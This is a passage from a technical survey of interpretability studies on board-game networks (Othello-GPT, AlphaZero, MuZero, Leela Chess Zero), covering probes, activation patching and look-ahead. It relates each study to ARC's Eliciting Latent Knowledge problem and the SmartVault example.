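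Networks trained on large sets of human games initially looked sounder than those trained on random ones. The look-ahead strategy beat the next-token network trained on 16 million Lichess games from just under 39% of ordinary openings. The figure rose to 66.7% when each game began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86.4% with 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network keeps games on familiar paths because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones. This agrees with the detour results for championship Othello, where a few unusual moves revealed the problem.

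### Do the probed boards matter?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board found by a probe has little causal role in choosing moves. Choosing moves to confuse the probe was a poor way to make a network play illegal moves, and against the 10-million-game network it worked less often than random play (54.1% versus 67.3%). When it did work, the probe was usually not confused. Only 14.4% of that network's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read out. Finally, the direction in activation space that most affected the probe was almost at right angles to the one that most affected the next-token prediction.

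The earlier edits to the internal board representations of Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess network seem to show the opposite, because the networks' moves changed to match the edited boards. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also reports near-perfect edits to Othello-GPT along directions found by linear probes.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from which layers the researchers examined. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the final layer. In the earlier experiments, edits worked in the middle layers but had almost no effect in the final one, so one would expect the board representation and the next-move prediction to be independent there. Balogh and Jelasity also measured gradients and attack success without editing the board representation, so their results don't contradict a causal role for it in earlier layers.

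If most of the network's illegal moves are also illegal on the board the probe recovers, then the network often represents the board correctly but still outputs an illegal move. The error would then occur in the step from board to move, and a reporter that read the board could be right even when the network's output is wrong.

### A board computed by many local rules

Even a network that passes the consistency tests may not use a procedure like one a programmer would write. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how Othello-GPT computes its board in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which they call an interim report. Their best guess is that the model combines many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board.

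When a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, since the new disc may have captured the discs beside it. But the rule also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error. Probes at successive layers show the network's estimates for individual tiles rising and falling in this way before they settle.

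The model also seems to compute legal moves from the board locally. The board has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In layers 4 to 6, Lin and colleagues found neurons that identify 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. They also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps predict legal moves because corner moves are impossible at the start and common near the end.

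*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree uses up to four yes-or-no tests on the board and the latest move to predict how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Setting the neurons for one pattern to zero cut the matching move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when the same move was legal because of a different pattern. Those figures exclude squares near the centre, where the effects were less specific. The effect is selective but small, so the network must have other ways to reach the same prediction. The trees also leave roughly half of the layer unexplained.

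This is evidence against a world model in the sense of a single compact program for updating the board. It is much weaker evidence against a world model in the sense of a representation of the current board, because many imperfect rules can together produce an accurate board state that later layers use. The network trained on random games has a compression precision of 0.98, and editing its internal representation of the board changes its moves in the right way.

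Readers of Lin and colleagues' post also pointed out that a transformer may have no tidier way to compute the board. The obvious algorithm replays up to 60 moves one after another, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't compute each board from the finished previous one, because both should be finished at the same layer. One commenter compared the network to a circuit for addition, which performs simple local operations in parallel and shows no obvious sign of the algorithm it implements. The neurons could therefore contain a mass of local rules and still carry out a systematic computation. For a reporter, it matters more whether the computed board stays correct on unusual move histories, which seems to depend heavily on the training data.

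### What inconsistency would do to a reporter

None of these studies trained a reporter, but the two kinds of error would affect one differently. Suppose two sequences of actions leave the SmartVault in exactly the same state, but the predictor represents that state differently after each. A direct translator might answer that the diamond is safe after one sequence and missing after the other, and both answers would be correct translations of the predictor's representations. Penalizing contradictory answers during training would then penalize the reporter the trainers want. A human simulator could avoid the penalty as long as the simulated person's beliefs were consistent.

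A failure to distinguish states is worse, because it can leave a reporter with nothing to translate. The Othello networks tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. The vault's predictor could similarly merge two situations that produce the same footage, such as a real diamond and a good fake when nothing later on camera depends on which one is there. ARC assumes that the difference affects the predictor's loss. If it doesn't, the predictor may never represent the difference, and no reporter could then recover the answer from its activations.

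The vault's search may choose action sequences unlike anything in the training data. The predictor could be wrong about these sequences, and a direct translator would pass on its mistakes. Checks might miss this problem because trainers would label ordinary cases and test the reporter on more of them, where even the shortest-path and championship networks look reliable.

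## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero and the learned model in MuZero

AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing agents from DeepMind, have the SmartVault's division between a predictor and the search that uses it, which the networks discussed so far lack. Both search by trying out moves on the predictor, which computes what each move leads to. The designers supplied AlphaZero's predictor, which is the rules of the game, but MuZero's is a neural network that had to learn how the game works.

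### AlphaZero's network and search

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and returns a policy $p$, which gives a probability for each move, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates the game's outcome. The input shows where every piece stands, so unlike Othello-GPT, the network doesn't have to work out the board. It has 20 blocks of convolutional layers, and each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations.

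The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts at the top of the tree and chooses a move at every position it passes through. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule for this choice, which MuZero inherited from AlphaZero. The search picks the move $a$ with the largest

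$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found after $a$ so far, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $c$ sets how much the policy counts. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. If they go on looking equally good, the search will try the first move about 25 times before it tries the second at all.

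When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the game engine computes that position exactly from the rules, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The network evaluates the position, and the search adds its evaluation to the averages along the path. During training, AlphaZero plays against itself and runs 800 simulations per move. Training moves the policy towards the share of simulations each move received, and the value towards the game's final result, so the network learns to predict some of what the search would find.

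Anyone can query AlphaZero's built-in rules about any legal move, including one AlphaZero would never play, and get the correct resulting position. But programmers wrote these rules, so they contain no latent knowledge to elicit. The rules also don't predict which reply an opponent will choose, so the search uses the network to estimate that. Everything AlphaZero learned about chess is in the network, and researchers again need probes to read it.

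### Which human concepts become readable, and when

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, for details such as forks, pins and pawn structure. The positions for the probes came from 100,000 human games, although AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself.

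For each concept, they trained a probe on every block of the network at many checkpoints over a million training steps. With $z_n$ for the activations on position $n$ and $c_n$ for the concept's value there, the probe minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|w\|_1 + |b|\right).$$

The last term penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe is logistic. The table gives some results.

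| Concept | Where and when the probe could read it |
|---|---|
| How many pieces each side has | Everywhere, including in the raw input |
| Stockfish's total score | Hardly at all before step 16,000; $R^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks from step 64,000 |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate next move | More accurately with each part of the network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Best in an early block, then much worse |
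| Pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Poorly everywhere |

Many concepts started becoming readable around step 32,000. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, AlphaZero also went from choosing opening moves almost uniformly to playing standard ones. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He judged that the network evaluated material much better at step 32,000 than at step 16,000, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

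McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw input and on random targets. Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input, so they count as readable in the sense used here. The network put information about these concepts in a form that a linear probe can use. It can't have added information, because every concept is a function of the position.

The probe trained to predict Stockfish's total score made errors that partly reflected AlphaZero's different evaluation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a pending capture because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture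 into account.

None of these results shows that AlphaZero uses the concepts. McGrath and colleagues come closest by predicting the network's value output from human concepts. By training step 128,000, the weights for the pieces were close to the values taught to beginners. King safety, threats and mobility started to matter from around step 32,000. But these calculations use concept scores computed from the position, not the activations the probes found, so they describe how AlphaZero evaluates positions without showing which internal features produce the evaluation.

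The researchers write that their probes measure only correlation and may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. They also see no $R^2$ threshold above which a concept definitely counts as represented. A low score does not prove that a concept is absent, because a probe restricted to a few activations can miss a concept spread over many squares, which may be why pawn concepts scored poorly.

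They did not intervene, and they explain why intervening is difficult in chess. If a queen shields its king from an attacking piece, an experimenter can't make the queen safe from capture and keep everything else the same, because moving the queen puts the king in check. An experimenter could edit the activations instead, but that might push the network into states it never enters in normal play. Researchers later edited activations in Leela Chess Zero, an open engine trained in the same way, to test for look-ahead.

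### Concepts that nobody had labelled

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used AlphaZero's search to find concepts without labels. When the search prefers one line of play to another, they assume that it does so because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ those at the same depth in a rejected one. They look for the vector $v$ that solves

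$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T.$$

The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. A vector of zeros also satisfies it, so a practical version needs a margin between the two sides. To narrow the set of possible vectors, the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different depths. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, they used only positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

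A vector can satisfy these constraints without representing a useful concept. For instance, a vector that tracked how good the player's position is would tend to separate preferred lines from rejected ones. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tests whether the concept can be taught to another network. The student is an earlier checkpoint that chooses AlphaZero's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers train it to match AlphaZero's policy on some of these positions and test it on others. Students improved more on the concept's positions than on random ones. They also improved more on the concept's positions than students trained on random positions did. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

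The other filter is for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from human games and as many from its own games, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from human games, however many they used. This removed a further 27.1%. A concept that passes is more typical of the positions AlphaZero reaches, but people may still know it, since a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

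Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tested the concepts. Each player attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
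| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four players improved, but the study had no comparison group that looked at unrelated AlphaZero games. The players may partly have learned to guess which moves AlphaZero tends to play, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them.

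In one puzzle that illustrates what the grandmasters were learning, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where a black pawn attacks it, and then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster moved it straight to e3. AlphaZero's detour draws the pawn to h6 and weakens the cover around Black's king, though it seems to waste a move. In one continuation, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four afterwards.

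This is reasonable evidence that a network can hold knowledge nobody has labelled, and that people can learn some of it. But the method doesn't produce a statement of what that knowledge is. Schut and colleagues write that they use puzzles to bypass the need for a language shared by humans and AI. The grandmasters had to work out the meaning from examples, whereas a reporter in ELK has to answer in human language.

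Schut and colleagues also provide some evidence that AlphaZero uses concepts, though they obtained it with known ones. They took a standard set of puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme, and shifted the activations towards the vector for that theme:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v.$$

This edit made AlphaZero's policy solve more of the puzzles, and the vectors that best fitted held-out positions helped most. However, the best setting overall was $\beta = 0.01$, at which the edit removes 100 times as much of the original activation as it adds of the concept. Without a comparison to an edit that shrinks the activations by the same amount and adds a random vector, the improvement is suggestive at most.

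### A model of reward, value and policy

MuZero doesn't have the rules to search with. It learns three functions instead:

$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns the observations $o$ into a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ predicts the policy and value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position. The search works as before, but it builds its tree by applying $g$ repeatedly, so every position after the first is represented only by a vector of learned numbers. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

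During training, MuZero applies $g$ along the moves played in a recorded game and compares its predictions with what happened. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k)\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy from the search, $z$ the game's outcome (or an estimate of future reward) and $u$ the actual reward. No term compares a hidden state with the board. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, the training never asks the hidden states to decode observations.

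The theory behind this is the value equivalence principle, which He and colleagues credit to Grimm and colleagues. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ gives reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to $s'$. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that estimates how much reward each state will bring, the Bellman update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if it gives the right update for every combination of them. It can be wrong about everything else.

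Suppose the SmartVault's agent gets a reward of 1 for every minute the diamond is on its pedestal and 0 once the diamond is gone for good. Every policy then gets zero reward after the loss, whether a robber took the diamond or a falling beam crushed it. A model can therefore use a single hidden state for both outcomes and still predict reward and value perfectly, and a search can plan with it as well as with a full simulation. But a reporter could not determine from that state whether someone stole the diamond, even if the theft and the accident looked completely different on camera.

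Value equivalence allows a model to drop such facts but doesn't require it to. The function $h$ receives the whole observation, and the hidden state may keep more than the agent needs. Researchers therefore have to examine trained models to find out what they contain.

### Accuracy away from the usual play

Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They used each agent's learned model to predict how much reward a sequence of actions would bring, then compared the prediction with the true environment. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, predictions over a few steps were nearly perfect, but errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even within the number of steps used in training. They also tested every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole and of four actions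 for the other tasks. The model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

They then tested how well a search could plan using the model. They replaced the value network with simulated play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. When the search gave every action equal weight, it partly worked for the pole and failed completely on the other two tasks. When the learned policy guided the search, planning did better than the policy alone for the pole and the spacecraft, but the gains were small compared with those from planning in the true environment.

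MuZero can still play well because the search rule described at the start of this section uses the policy to direct most simulations to actions the agent would probably take anyway. The model is most accurate for those actions. It is a separate function that accepts any action, but its accuracy depends on the policy. It is least accurate for actions the agent rejects, which are the ones an engineer would most want to ask about. He et al. used simple tasks, so these results may not carry over to chess.

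To examine what the hidden states contain, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero with a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the hidden state. They used 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for familiar positions and stayed accurate for a few steps of $g$, but they had blurred by 20 steps. The Atari reconstructions were worse, and in Breakout the ball was sometimes missing even before $g$ was applied. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), whose main analysis did not use this decoder, had also found that predicted hidden states often drift away from the ones $h$ produces for the real situation.

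Because $g$ is not given the rules, MuZero's search also explores impossible moves. In Gomoku it placed stones on occupied points and continued after one side had won, and the hidden states for these positions decoded to blurred boards. The value still accurately predicted who had won for about ten steps past the end of the game, even when the board could no longer be recovered.

Guei and colleagues argue that the search tolerates such errors because it averages many values, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations kept improving play. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search ran thousands of simulations, probably because the errors accumulated.

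The decoder was trained together with the agent, which pushed the hidden states to keep the information the decoder needed. An ordinary MuZero may retain less. In Breakout, the reconstructions were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, but the agent's scores showed no clear trend. With the setting used in the main experiments, the agent scored 384 at a weight of 1 and 359 at a weight of 25. Evidently, an agent could play just as well without a hidden state that can be decoded into a good picture of the game.

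A poorly decoded picture doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks the information, though. An agent that plays Breakout well has to respond to the ball, so its hidden state probably contains information about where the ball is going. But the ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's reconstruction error. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues for this reason that the same probe cannot evaluate both a state built for forecasting and one built for deciding.

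A reconstruction loss makes a model keep more of what its sensors record. In the SmartVault, this would help a reporter distinguish a theft from a falling beam if the camera recorded the difference, but it wouldn't help the reporter distinguish a real diamond from a fake that looks the same in all the footage.

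## Look-ahead inside a chess policy network

AlphaZero and MuZero look ahead by running a search program on top of their networks. Leela Chess Zero, an open engine trained much like AlphaZero, also has such a search, but its network plays strong chess without it. The network takes a position and, in one pass, gives a probability for every legal move. A Lichess account that used only a slightly smaller Leela network to choose its moves reached a rating above 2600. If a network like this looks ahead, it has to do so in its activations.

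The network in the main experiments is a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. Each of the 64 squares serves as a token, and every square can attend to every other. Two output heads share these layers. The policy head scores a move from the final activations at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it moves to. The value head combines all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The network is not explicitly trained to output any move after the next one.

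### Evidence from the squares of future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) searched for look-ahead in positions where it would be most needed. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They discarded puzzles that a tiny Leela network of 390,000 parameters could solve, puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, and puzzles where the tiny network didn't strongly predict the opponent's reply, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

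For activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each position with a small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that made the original best move bad in Leela's evaluation but barely affected the tiny network's output, so that patching would target computations the tiny network lacks. They copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the right move, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

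In the early layers, the changed square mattered most. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the policy head reads it directly. In between, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 remaining squares averaged 0.55. The square where the opponent's reply lands wasn't important in the same way, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why.

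This result alone doesn't require look-ahead. The square h4 might matter because the rook already attacks it in the current position. Experiments on attention heads make that explanation less likely.

In L12H12, an attention head in layer 12, a single attention weight controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to the choice of the first move. In most puzzles the effect of zeroing the single weight was smaller, so the head is probably one of several routes for this information.

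Other heads attend along the legal moves of one type of piece. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspection. When the third move would bring a rook to h4, for example, they blocked what the rook heads carry out of h4, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still take account of the move itself, but not of what the rook would do after arriving. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. No rook stands on h4 yet, so the rook heads in particular probably matter there because the network treats h4 as a square that a rook will occupy.

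The third line of evidence is a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares. Let $t_1$ be the square where the first move lands. The probability that the third move lands on square $y$ is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right),$$

where $h_y$ is the activation vector at square $y$, and training sets $U$, $V$ and $c$. The form copies the way an attention head matches squares. The probe's accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. With only one comparison between two vectors, the probe has little capacity to work out chess tactics itself.

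Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for positions like these, and they don't have a description of the algorithm. Sacrifices dominate their puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. They also followed only the best line in each position and didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search.

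### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. The effect of a future square was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the solver then played somewhere else, and weak when the solver captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This held for moves 1 to 3 and for moves 3 to 5, so the network seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms for later moves. The seventh move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead, because patching that move's square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network.

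Probes recovered the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but Cruz found no clear sign that the network uses them. Patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The puzzles are a poor test of this, however, because the filter keeps those in which the opponent has one obvious reply. The opponent's moves correspond to the robber's moves in the SmartVault, which are the part of the future its predictor most needs.

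Cruz tested whether the network considers more than one line by selecting puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% to each of two first moves and predicted with high confidence how each line would continue. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, and Cruz concludes from this that the network considers several sequences.

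The network seems to represent both lines, but this is weak evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must sum to one, so anything that weakens one candidate raises the probability of the other, even if the two never interact before the output. L12H12 carried information within each line, with no significant exchange between them, although Cruz found some exchange in handmade positions with two different checkmates. The groups of puzzles were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela and relates it to the design of the policy head. A head that scores each move from its own pair of squares can do so without any exchange between the lines.

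Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, a reporter could read some future moves from the network. But a network that matches patterns may represent future moves only for the kinds of lines that appeared in its training, and an engineer's question about an odd move would probably involve a different kind of line.

### Solutions that the output drops

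Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026) and found that the network often ranks the correct move first partway through its computation but ends up choosing another.

Sandmann and colleagues mainly used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the output the network would give if it stopped there. In an ordinary transformer, each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the lens skips the later layers and passes the middle layer's vector straight to the output head. Leela also rescales the vector after each addition, so the researchers kept the rescaling in the later layers and set only those layers' additions to zero. They then passed the resulting vectors for all 64 squares to the policy head and obtained a full set of move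 probabilities for every layer.

The lens has no trained parameters, so it can't learn to do the computation itself, as a strong probe can. However, it shows only which move to play, and it works only if a middle layer stores information in a form the policy head can use. To check this, the researchers had the policies read from different layers play each other. The policy read from the input alone rated 351 Elo. From layer 5 to layer 10 the ratings stayed between about 990 and 1,080, and after layer 13, the second-to-last, the rating was 1,670. The full network reached 2,268.

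The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 general puzzles, and some of the puzzles it failed had been solved at an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. To study them further, they applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the full Lichess collection and found 8,648 positions where the correct first move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. They also required the network to find the rest of the line once given the first move. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison.

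In one forgotten puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and then mate with a rook on a1. The table shows the probability of the queen sacrifice and of the quiet pawn move that narrowly beat it. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on b1 | 62.9% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 40.5% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Pawn to b5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 26.6% | 35.8% | 8.9% | 36.1% |

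The example also shows why a correct move in an early layer is weak evidence of look-ahead. The sacrifice already had a 62.9% probability after the first layer, probably because it captures a piece, and the network can't have calculated the mate by then. Since the lens yields a top move at every layer, some of those moves will be correct by luck or for reasons other than look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. A bilinear probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. By their criterion for the patching effect, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the positions they could test this way.

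A stricter test checked whether the hidden solution depends on look-ahead. It used 2,068 positions where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. After the single link in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first's was cut, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the other links in that head were cut. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds on how often the solution depends on look-ahead, because information can travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead supports the solution in a substantial share of the positions, but a rule of thumb could have found the move in some of the rest.

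The change happens very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still on top after the final attention step, so the last feed-forward network alone removed it. The solutions involve a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. This suggested a general preference for safe play. To measure it, the researchers took scores $c$ from Stockfish 8, for such things as king safety and threats, and computed the change each layer's policy would produce on average:

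$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, $s$ is the position, and $s_m$ is the position after $m$. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

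They then steered against this shift by computing the direction in activation space that most increases the weight the final policy gives to the opponent's threats, and pushing the layer 13 activations the opposite way on every square. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the strength of the push using the general puzzles, where the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing along random directions helped much less.

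Sandmann and colleagues take this as causal evidence that a learned preference for safety overrides the computed solution. The preference clearly affects the output, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often the push recovered a solution the network had already computed. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a network that plays more aggressively will find some of them without having worked them out. In the general set, the push also led the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The figure for forgotten puzzles in that set was higher, at 62.4%, so an earlier solution does seem to make a difference.

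The training objective does not explain the lost solutions. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so training would have rewarded the solutions if such positions had come up. They suggest that the network plays safe because this works in ordinary games, and that it does the same in rare positions where safe play fails. Removing the last layer would not fix the problem, because that layer adds about 600 Elo points to the network's overall play.

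### The value head, before and after the move

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chose. The researchers made this comparison by playing each move on the board and giving the network the new position. At the puzzle position itself, the value head's estimate does not reflect the win either, so the 97.0% figure is not evidence that the value head detects a win that the policy misses from the same position.

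| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the example with the queen sacrifice, the value head gives Black an 8.3% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 99.3% after it.

The value head's low estimate before the move appears to reflect the policy's own move probabilities. Under the Bellman update, described earlier for MuZero, a position's value should equal the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by how likely the policy is to play each move. For the forgotten puzzles, this calculation gives an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the right move, which the policy plays with an average probability of 16.9%. The value head therefore roughly predicts the result if the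 policy keeps choosing moves as it does, so its estimate of whether a position is winning already includes the policy's tendency to miss the win. This counts against treating the value head as a separable predictor, even though it is a separate output.

### Asking about other lines

In many of the forgotten puzzles, the network represents a winning line and the representation affects its computation, but the move it outputs doesn't reflect that line. This is a real case of the gap that ELK concerns, between what a model represents and what it outputs. Karvonen's chess model had a similar gap when it played below its ability after random openings.

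However, these hidden solutions could be found, and the puzzles counted as forgotten, only because the right moves were already known. Otherwise, a person using the logit lens would see different top moves at different layers and would usually do best to trust the last layer. A reporter would have to learn in which positions an earlier layer is right. Trainers could label such positions in chess, where they or a stronger engine can check the answer, but not in the cases that worry ARC, where the answer can't be checked.

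Separability also requires that one can ask about a line the network isn't going to play. The bilinear probe comes closest to allowing this, because it takes the first move's square as an input. On solved puzzles, that square can come from the network's own choice. On forgotten puzzles, the network chooses a different move, so Sandmann and colleagues supplied the correct square, and the probe still found the third move with up to 79% accuracy. This is a limited way of asking what would follow a move that the network was about to reject.

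But the rejected move was the best on the board, and an earlier layer had already ranked it first. None of these studies tested the probe on a blunder, or on an ordinary move that was never a serious candidate. The network has little need to compute what follows such a move, since it only has to give the move a low probability. An engineer can play the blunder on a board and run the network on the new position, and the policy head will then suggest a reply. In that case, the rules of chess produce the new position from outside the network, as they do in AlphaZero, so the network does only part of the prediction.

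Researchers could test this directly with existing tools. They could let Leela play out lines that begin with mediocre and bad moves, train the same probe on those lines, and compare the probe's accuracy at each layer with the first move's probability. If accuracy fell towards that of a random network as the first move became less likely, the represented future would be part of how the policy chooses its move, and a reporter could read little about any other future.

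## Planning inside a model-free Sokoban agent

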